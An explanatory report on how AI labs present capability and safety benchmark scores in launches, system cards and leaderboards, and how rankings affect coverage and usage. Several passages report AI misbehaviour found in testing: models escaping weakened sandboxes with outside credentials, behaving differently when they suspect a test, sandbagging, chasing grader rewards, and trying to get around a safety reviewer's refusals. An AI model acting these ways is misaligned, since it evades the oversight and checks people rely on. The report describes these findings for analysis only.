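# Benchmark scores in AI model launches, and why safety results rarely sell models

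## The parts of a model launch and the kinds of score in it

AI developers introduce each new model with test scores. The best-known tests measure ability, such as how many exam questions a model gets right or how much broken software it can repair. Developers also run safety tests, which measure how often a model does harm, how easily someone can make it do harm, and how much it could help a person who intends harm. Ability scores usually come first in the announcement, while most safety results appear further down the page or in a separate document that can run past 200 pages.

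Launches lead with ability rather than safety partly because ability scores are easier to read. A score sells a model best when a stranger can understand it at a glance, which requires that rival models have taken the same test and that readers agree a higher score is better. Ability scores mostly meet both conditions, at least on their face. Safety scores have trouble meeting the second, even before they are compared with rivals' scores.

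### What a developer publishes on launch day

The main part of a model launch is the launch post, the announcement on the developer's own website. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two models on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Its post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covers professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, then safety and alignment (whether a model does what its makers and users intend), then prices. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had launched its own models eight days earlier. Anthropic's post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has its safety section in a similar place, after coding, cybersecurity and science.

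The headline scores appear in the opening lines and the main chart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model, the September 2026 predecessor of the November models, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). The English text in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* begins by calling Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", but the scores immediately after that sentence all measure ability.

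Most launches also include a table or chart against rivals. Google's comparison for Gemini 4 Neon, another model from November 2026, listed Neon at 61 on a well-known index of ability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57, according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*. Google also included two other tests on which Neon lost to Opus 5.5. It claimed Neon's "lowest rate of lies yet" in internal testing, but this compares only Google's own models, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between Google and Anthropic.

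The system card (some developers say model card) is the long document in which a developer reports its safety tests and its judgement of the risks. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos has looser restrictions and goes to vetted organisations. The card covers catastrophic risks first, then cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts on a computer, alignment, and the model's welfare. Capabilities come last, from page 166. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, with some outside testers. It also reported unflattering results, such as that the model is "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models.

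Outsiders then publish their own results. Nine days after the GPT-6.2 launch, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on GDPx in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GDPx is a new test of 206 tasks from eleven fields in which they expect AI to matter most. At about the same time, Zvi Mowshowitz collected the outside scores to date, along with users' complaints, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, an issue of his AI newsletter. He remarked that OpenAI had, as always, somewhat selected the graphs in its own post to flatter the model.

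### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Three benchmarks recur in launches from the past few years.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Its makers drew on practice tests for the GRE, the American graduate-school entrance exam, and for US medical licensing (Bansal and Maini, 2025, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*). A question might list four organs and ask which one makes insulin. The score is the percentage of right answers, and random guessing earns about 25%.

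GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The name stands for "Google-proof Q&A". Skilled people from outside the field got about a third of the answers right even with web access, while people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got about two thirds. Developers usually quote GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most outsiders didn't. A GPQA-style question might give the lifetimes of two quantum states, a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, and ask which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell the states apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has a blurred energy, calculate the blur (about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state) and pick the gap that exceeds it. GPQA is scored the same way as MMLU.

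SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Model developers mostly quote results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. For example, a user might report that a date function crashes on 29 February. The model receives the report and all of the project's code, and has to write a change that fixes the fault. The tester applies the change and runs the project's own tests. The model succeeds only if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and those that passed before still pass. The score is the share of problems the model fixes.

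All three benchmarks have become less useful as models have improved. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near its limit that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University, found that models match or beat the human baseline on MMLU and have reached or approached it on GPQA Diamond. It also reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to near 100% in 2025, though the raw scores of strong models in late 2025 were around 76 or 77%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists GPQA Diamond and a harder version of MMLU under "legacy evaluations" on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

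Recent launches cite newer tests. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 included Agents' Last Exam (office-type jobs with many steps), FrontierCode 2.0 (programming), Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work through a command line) and AutomationBench. The system card for Fable 5.1 includes SWE-bench Pro, a successor to the older set, and OSWorld 2.0, on which a model operates a computer. These tests also become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI says that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, and Artificial Analysis already lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions known for its difficulty, as legacy and has replaced it with a "Diamond" version.

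A benchmark score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, settings and prompts through which the tester runs the model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6.2 Astra with two harnesses. In the figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, Astra scored 100.0% with an adapter for its developer's own software and 70.3% with the standard harness, which also cost about six times as much to run. Both scores are accurate, but a launch post may include only one.

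### Three kinds of safety score

A safety score is any published number on how often a model does harm, can be made to do harm, or acts outside its instructions. Most safety scores measure one of these three things, and a reader who confuses them can mistake a bad result for a good one.

**Some scores measure how the model behaves when nobody is pushing it.** Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks couldn't be solved inside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Lower is better, but because the scenarios were designed to tempt the models, 3.1% doesn't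 estimate how often Mythos 5.2 would do this in ordinary use. The new models also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested, and the percentages don't show how much.

On other tests of behaviour, a higher score is better. Alignment is one of the eleven fields in GDPx, for example, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on it, four times the previous best. This was largely because in healthcare and insurance tasks it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz, who reports that result, still thinks Astra is "pretty misaligned" because it drifts from what the user wanted and aims for whatever an automatic grader would reward.

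**How well the model withstands attack.** The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for a user. A lower rate is better, but a model that declined every request would have a perfect rate and be useless, so testers also count refusals. Because refusing can be right or wrong, Anthropic's system card has one test with harmful requests and another with harmless ones. Anthropic announced, as good news for customers, that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Help Net Security relays the company's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. Without that assurance, the drop could also mean that the safeguards had become weaker.

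Even a plain refusal rate is a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.14% of queries were hateful and 5.9% were sexual. The result for hateful content is 0.049 × 0.0014, or 7 in 100,000 queries. For sexual content it is 0.152 × 0.0593, or 9 in 1,000, which is more than a hundred times higher. (The paper's table gives 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula.) Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates, in which a rude joke and a recipe for poison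 can count the same.

**What dangerous things the model could do.** A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A higher score means the model is both more capable and riskier. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A model with the higher score would be more useful both to someone defending a web browser and to someone attacking it. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of this kind, and OpenAI presented the result as one of the model's achievements. Yu and colleagues illustrate the general point with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is clearly more capable than the much older GPT-2 but may rate as less safe, because GPT-2 could never have helped anyone design a weapon. A low score doesn't always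 mean a model lacks the ability, since it may have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's system card has a section on that possibility.

### Arena and the composite indices

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score, usually under the management of a third party. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks them by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the more helpful answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which only the gap between two ratings matters. If one model is ahead by $d$ points, its expected share of the votes against the other is

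$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Bansal and Maini give an example in which an AI judge stood in for the voters. It preferred one model 489 times and the other 314 times, a split of 61 to 39. Arena's method turned those results into ratings of 1040 and 959, and the formula converts the 81-point gap back into a 61% win rate.

The gaps at the top of the real ranking are much smaller. In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general board with 1527 points, give or take 10, and the tenth model had 1501, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the weekly ranking report of the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, the leader would win about 54 of every 100 votes against the tenth model. Second place was 7 points behind, which is within the margin of error, so the site would call that a tie. It also notes that the ranking reflects taste and does not test ability.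 Developers can tune models to that taste, according to critics whom Stanford HAI cites. Taste also affects how safe behavior scores, because people vote for the answer that helped them more, and a model that declines a request, even rightly, will probably lose the vote.

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Google used in its comparison for Neon, has nine tests in four groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general), none of which is for safety. The people who make an index choose how much each test counts. For its separate Decision Index, Artificial Analysis publishes a table with the metric and weight for each of six tests. With an index, readers don't have to go through nine separate tables, and a developer needs to win only on the total.

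In the same fortnight in late November, three companies could truthfully claim first place because they led different rankings. Google led Arena's general board, OpenAI led GDPx, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its most expensive setting. Mowshowitz has the leaders tied at 62 when Fable is run one setting lower.

### Who reads a launch

Buyers are the obvious audience. A week after Astra came out, OpenAI published a second announcement for businesses, *GPT‑6 Astra* (the version for work). It included customers' praise, prices and a safety result that an office manager would understand: how often the model exposes confidential information, shares a dashboard too widely or deletes data. Programmers who build products on a model look at the coding scores and the price per million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. Journalists get briefings.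 Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that Astra might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability.

Investors also read the scores, and Bansal and Maini list impressing clients and investors among the purposes of evaluation. Researchers choosing an employer presumably read them too. Regulators have more use for the system card than for the launch post. In its card, Anthropic describes the framework it uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It engages outside testers under that framework.

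## Where capability and safety results appear in launches

### Shared tests among the models of 2025

Stanford HAI checked how often rival developers publish scores on the same tests. It took seven well-known models from 2025 and made two tables, one with nine tests of general ability and one with nine tests of what it calls responsible AI, an umbrella term for safety, fairness, privacy, honesty and the like. A tick means that the developer reported a result on that test. The ticks add up like this:

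| Model | Developer | Ability tests reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI tests reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

The ability tests include MMLU, GPQA, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have results on eight of the nine, so any two of them share at least seven tests. The responsible AI results barely overlap. GPT-5.2's only result is on StrongREJECT, a test of whether people can talk a model into harmful answers, and no other developer in the table reported that test. The only other results are three for Claude and one for Mistral, so a reader could compare two developers on at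 most one of the nine tests.

The nine responsible-AI tests are also a mixed group. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and in MakeMePay one model tries to con another out of money. Cybench (hacking exercises) and WMDP (knowledge useful for making weapons) measure dangerous capabilities, so the table would be harder to read than the capability table even if every cell were filled.

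Stanford HAI chose the eighteen tests, and a different selection would have given different totals. Developers may have dropped some tests because they were old, but age can't explain much of the gap. Most of the responsible-AI tests date from 2024, while MMLU, which developers still quoted, dates from 2020. The empty column for Grok 4.1 is weak evidence about safety in particular, because xAI reported none of the ability tests either. Google and DeepSeek provide stronger evidence, because they reported eight and six ability tests, respectively, but no responsible-AI tests.

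Stanford HAI warns against treating the empty cells as proof of neglect. Developers run safety tests internally, check alignment and pay people to attack their models (red-teaming), but they rarely publish results on tests that their rivals also use. The ranking sites don't fill the gap, since Artificial Analysis, Arena and the research group Epoch AI mostly measure reasoning, coding, mathematics or work with images. Stanford HAI's reports for 2024 and 2025 also pointed out this imbalance.

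### What developers disclose, and what outsiders add

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger sample than these eighteen tests and seven models. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, including system cards, blog posts and press releases, and 183 sources that appeared after a release. Outsiders alone produced 152 of the later sources. The researchers scored them all on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind the data and content moderation.

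They found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But the outsiders' work in this sample came after release, so it couldn't inform anyone reading the news on launch day. Outsiders also can't find out where the training data came from or what training cost unless the developer tells them.

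Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, and the interviews come closest to explaining the pattern. These disclosures tend to lose priority unless they help a product win users or a regulator demands them. If that is right, safety results get space in a launch when they help sell the product or when a law requires them.

The study does not count tests that bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, run with developers, because those tests mostly concern risks such as biological weapons. Anthropic's recent system cards open with these risks. So reporting on bias could have shrunk while reporting on catastrophic risk grew, and the study would have recorded only the first change.

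The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rougher measure of openness. It checks AI companies against 100 indicators, from training data to a model's effects after release. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with the largest gaps in training data, computing resources and impact after release. But the index looks at risk tests only in broad terms, as Reuel and colleagues point out. The fall therefore mainly shows that companies became more secretive in general, and doesn't show that they published fewer safety scores.

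### Inside one launch: GPT-6 Astra

The counts so far cover models from 2025 and earlier. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a harder case for the claim that developers keep safety out of sight, because the announcement mentioned alignment in its first sentence. That sentence alone does not show how prominent safety was in the rest of the launch.

OpenAI put three capability scores in the second paragraph of its launch post, including the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which it obtained with its own harness. After a paragraph on who would get access and a testimonial from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, the post turns to alignment and gives its first safety figure. In a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, Astra did so in 0% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 48%. This comes before the first section heading, so someone who reads only the introduction will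 still see one safety result. The main section on alignment is sixth of seven, after computer use, professional work, coding, science and cybersecurity, and before availability and prices.

The full results are at the end of the post, in nine tables with 40 rows in total. Each table has columns for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and four rivals (three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). OpenAI left many of the rivals' cells blank. The next table shows how many rows have a score for at least one rival.

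| OpenAI's table, in the order of the post | Rows | Rows with a rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 3 |
| Professional | 7 | 6 |
| Coding | 6 | 6 |
| Academic | 4 | 4 |
| Science and health | 4 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3 |
| Alignment | 6 | 1 |
| Long context | 2 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 3 |

A rival's score appears in 26 of the 34 rows outside the alignment table, but in only one of the six rows in it. That row reports an internal test of how often a model causes harm while operating a computer, on tasks OpenAI picked because they provoke misbehaviour. Astra's rate was 2.4%, against 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 18.3% for Claude Fable 5. Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did worst at 22.0%.

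OpenAI published ability scores on which rivals beat Astra, which gives some reason to doubt that it left out the rivals' safety scores because they were flattering to the rivals. Astra trails at least one Claude model on five of the 26 rows in the ability tables and ties on another. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On the Artificial Analysis index, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. OpenAI may still be more sensitive about safety than about ability, but the post contains no evidence of that.

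Some of the blanks exist because the tests are tied to OpenAI's own software. Two of the six alignment rows involve Auto-Review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex that checks risky actions before the model takes them. One tests whether the model tries to get around a refusal from Auto-Review. Anthropic's models don't normally run inside Codex, so a comparison would mean little.

That doesn't explain the other three. OpenAI itself ran Claude models on the tests it wrote for design work, data science and database migration, and on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. For the one alignment comparison, it built a simple common harness so that every model worked under the same conditions. OpenAI evidently can test rivals' models when it wants to compare them. Running safety comparisons costs money and can start an argument about fairness, and perhaps OpenAI thought that one row was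 enough to support "most aligned".

The alignment table is also harder to read than the others. Five of its rows are marked "lower is better". The sixth, Impossible ExploitGym, has no such note and gives a score only for Astra, 100.0%, so readers have to infer from the rest of the post that this is a good result. Another row compares 0.00% for Astra with 0.29% for Sol. OpenAI's text says that Astra "never attempted" the behaviour, which is true of the test, but Sol, the older model, had done it only about three times in a thousand. An unfavourable finding, that monitors have more trouble following Astra's written reasoning than Sol's, appears in the text but in none of the tables.

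Some blanks in capability tables are there because of safety measures. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests, explaining in a footnote that these models refuse most of the questions. Anthropic had put strict biology safeguards on Fable, and their effect appears in OpenAI's table as a dash, which looks the same as a missing score.

On the same day, OpenAI published a second page, *Safety overview* (2026), which gives seven points for readers who want the safety case without the system card. The first is that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them, and so meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its framework. The launch post first presents the same ability as a perfect score on ExploitBench, in the second paragraph, and doesn't use the word "Critical" until the fifth section. Neither page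 is inaccurate, but people who read only one would get a rather different idea of what had happened depending on which they read.

The overview gives figures for only one result. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The overview also describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules), better at resisting prompt injection and safer in handling harmful requests, but it gives no rates for these. The launch post doesn't mention the simulation, although it is probably closer to ordinary work than the tests in the post, which OpenAI designed to provoke failures. Every comparison in the overview is with OpenAI's earlier models.

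### Launch posts from 2023 to 2026

Developers included safety numbers in launch posts well before Astra. The table lists the first figure in each of six launches and where safety appears.

| Launch | First figure | Where safety comes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam | Late section on risks: 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content |
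| o1-preview, September 2024 | 83% on a mathematics olympiad qualifier, against 13% for GPT-4o | Safety section straight after the first results: 84 out of 100 on a hard jailbreak test, against 22 for GPT-4o |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Alignment paragraph with a chart but no figure in the text |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Introduction, after the ability scores |
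| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Feats, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours | Sixth of eight sections |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November 2026 | Agents' Last Exam, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, in press summaries | Sixth of seven sections |

Six launches by two companies are too few to establish a trend, and both companies say more about safety than most companies do. But the launches do show that safety numbers were already appearing outside appendices in 2023. The jailbreak score was higher up in the o1-preview post than the safety section was in either of the November 2026 posts. The type of comparison has hardly changed. GPT-4's safety figure was compared with GPT-3.5's, o1-preview's with GPT-4o's, and Astra's first one with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Like Google's claim about Neon's lies, all three compare models from the same company.

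The June launch of Claude Fable 5 is an exception, because the first number in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), under 5%, concerns safeguards. Before giving it, Anthropic describes the model as the most capable it had ever made generally available and acknowledges that releasing such a model brings risks. Like the later drop in blocked requests for Fable 5.2, the number measures how often the safeguards get in a customer's way, not how much harm they stop.

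In the same post, Anthropic wrote that the level of misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. It gave no figure for this in the text. A chart followed, and its caption referred readers to section 6.2.3.1 of the system card for more detail.

Five months later, Anthropic opened its launch of Fable 5.2 with the model's achievements. It listed three working electronic devices that the model had designed from scratch, two open problems in the physics of black holes, and the Fermat proof before mentioning that the model was up to 30% faster and cheaper than the last one. Unlike a benchmark score, a feat like this can impress readers who don't know the scoring rule. It's hard to think of a safety result with the same quality. "The model did not break out of its sandbox" is good news, but readers may have assumed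 it anyway.

The safety results for Fable 5.2 were good, but they were compared only with those of other Claude models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, compared with 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On alignment, the article gives only Anthropic's statement that the new models did as well as or better than its recent ones on most measures. Anthropic did have a number, the 3.1% sandbox result for Mythos 5.2, but Help Net Security compares it only with four other Claude models. One of the four, Opus 5.5, was already at 3.3%, so the newest model was roughly level with a cheaper one.

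The GPT-6.2 launch went the same way. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports the Agents' Last Exam result first, as does Rojas. Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost, and beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost. OpenAI added that the Fable result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. A single sentence covers the scores, the costs and the exclusion, and it is still easy to follow.

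The safety news from that launch came mostly as risk levels. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both models are at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model at High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. A risk level summarizes many test results in one word, much as a composite index summarizes them in one number. But a higher level means that the model is more dangerous unless the safeguards work, and the level doesn't measure how well they work, so no developer can expect customers to prefer a "Critical" rating to a rival's "High".

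### Late, missing and very long system cards

Some models launched with no safety results at first. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, and the model went straight to the top of Chatbot Arena. Its model card came out about three weeks later, and critics complained that it was short on detail. Google said the card came later because the first release was experimental, although anyone could use it. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for programmers, with a full set of capability scores and no system card. It argued that GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time).

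Both companies had a point, since a developer can't write a long report for every trial version, and a model weaker than one already on the market probably adds little new risk. But each company decided for itself what counted as a release and what counted as frontier, and neither applied the same test to its capability scores. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro's Arena ranking while the model was still experimental, but for three weeks people had no way to look up its safety results.

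Anthropic went to the other extreme with Claude Fable 5, whose system card has 319 pages. In the summary near the front, Anthropic reports that the Mythos version had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. A customer who plans to let the model read email would care a good deal about that result.

Whether all those pages help depends on the reader. Mowshowitz reviews these cards for his newsletter more or less as they come out. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the November card, he says he has done so many that he now covers only what is new. He skips the summary of how Anthropic trained the model because it hasn't meaningfully changed. Most readers can't do this because they haven't read the last card and don't know which parts are boilerplate. They would have to find the important pages of a 319-page document on their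 own, which a busy office manager won't do.

A longer card doesn't give readers a standard for judging the results either. In a biological risk test in the November card, expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher number would have changed its decision. Without that number, readers can see that the figures rose but can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

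A long card does at least give a determined reader something to dispute. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for how much a model speeds up the company's own AI research. Mowshowitz thinks that was wrong. He cites a METR report from a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was already making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. The estimate was for a newer internal model, so it doesn't directly refute Anthropic's decision, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He could make this argument only because Anthropic had published its reasoning along with its decision. Nobody could have done the same for GPT-4.1, which had no card.

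## How a high capability score brings press, customers and investors

System cards have a few careful readers, but a high score on a well-known ranking reaches many people who will never open one. Developers hope that news sites will report the score, programmers and firms will try the model, some of them will keep paying for it, and investors will value the developer more highly. Each step is plausible, but some have much better evidence than others.

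### Press coverage of a first place

When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, the model went to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. Tom's Hardware put the narrow win over Opus 5.5 in the title of its article, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). In November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65 points. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that "the frontier changed hands again this week" and called the index the independent scorecard that both companies cite. Readers can follow either story without knowing which nine tests make up the index.

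Two articles aren't enough to show how much coverage a first place adds. A new model from Google would have been news anyway, and the same PYMNTS article also covered Muse Ember, a Meta model whose selling point was its price of $0.10 per million input tokens. Ranking first probably affects what the press writes about a model more than whether it gets covered.

Tom's Hardware also said in its headline that Carbon was the model least likely to hallucinate, meaning to state made-up facts with confidence. This came from another Artificial Analysis ranking, on which Carbon had the best score, 54 on a scale from -100 to 100. The article points out further down that this isn't a very good score. Apparently a reliability result can make the headline too, if an outside company has tested all the rivals and one of them came first.

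### How firms choose which models to try

Firms have more models to choose from than they can test on their own work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach models from many developers through one account, rose from 253 in January 2025 to 651 by December. The usual account is that firms pick a handful from public rankings and test those.

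The usage data fit this account but don't prove it. Demirer and colleagues also had records of which models firms used on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to about 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still did more than 90% of their work with one model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mostly experimenting. Firms that shortlist three models, try them and keep one would produce the same pattern. But the data don't show where a firm first heard of a model, and Azure's closed models at the time came mainly from OpenAI, so the choice was already limited for many firms.

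Researchers can survey buyers directly, but investors conduct some of the best-known surveys. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys by the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz, and by Kong, a software company. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) mentions in its description of the data that both venture firms have also invested in OpenRouter. An investor in AI companies would like a survey to show that spending is growing and that buyers care about quality. That doesn't make the answers false, but it's a reason to prefer records of what firms did.

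Other things besides rankings also influence which model a customer chooses. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) lists reasons why organisations pass over cheaper models that score about as well: the trouble of switching, trust in an established brand, contracts that cover liability, and engineers who don't know about the latest releases. A higher ranking could fix only the last of these. The foundation promotes open software, so it has an interest in the question.

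### Usage after a release

Economists have studied demand for language models mostly with OpenRouter's public data on how many tokens each model processes per day. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed three releases in early 2025 and found that use of a new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. His later work with Demirer covers six releases on OpenRouter and two on Azure. For each OpenRouter release, they plotted use of the new model and the five most popular existing models for about twenty days before and after launch.

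Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. Users moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier in February, grew quickly without visibly reducing use of other models, so it seems to have brought new work onto the platform.

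These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't rule out that something else changed in the same weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. But the pattern surprised people who expected programmers to switch models freely, since switching on OpenRouter takes almost no effort. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented the work, suggests that testing a new model may take more effort than it appears to, or that users have built their products around the old one.

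If the pattern is general, a high score helps a developer keep its customers and win new work, but doesn't quickly take customers from rivals. New work is worth a lot in a market growing this fast. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, found that weekly use of the leading models on OpenRouter tripled between August 2025 and February 2026. Market shares can move a long way through new work alone. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI gained a large share from both after it released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. The ten most used models of December 2025 didn't exist in February 2025, had about 30% of the tokens in September, and had about 60% by December.

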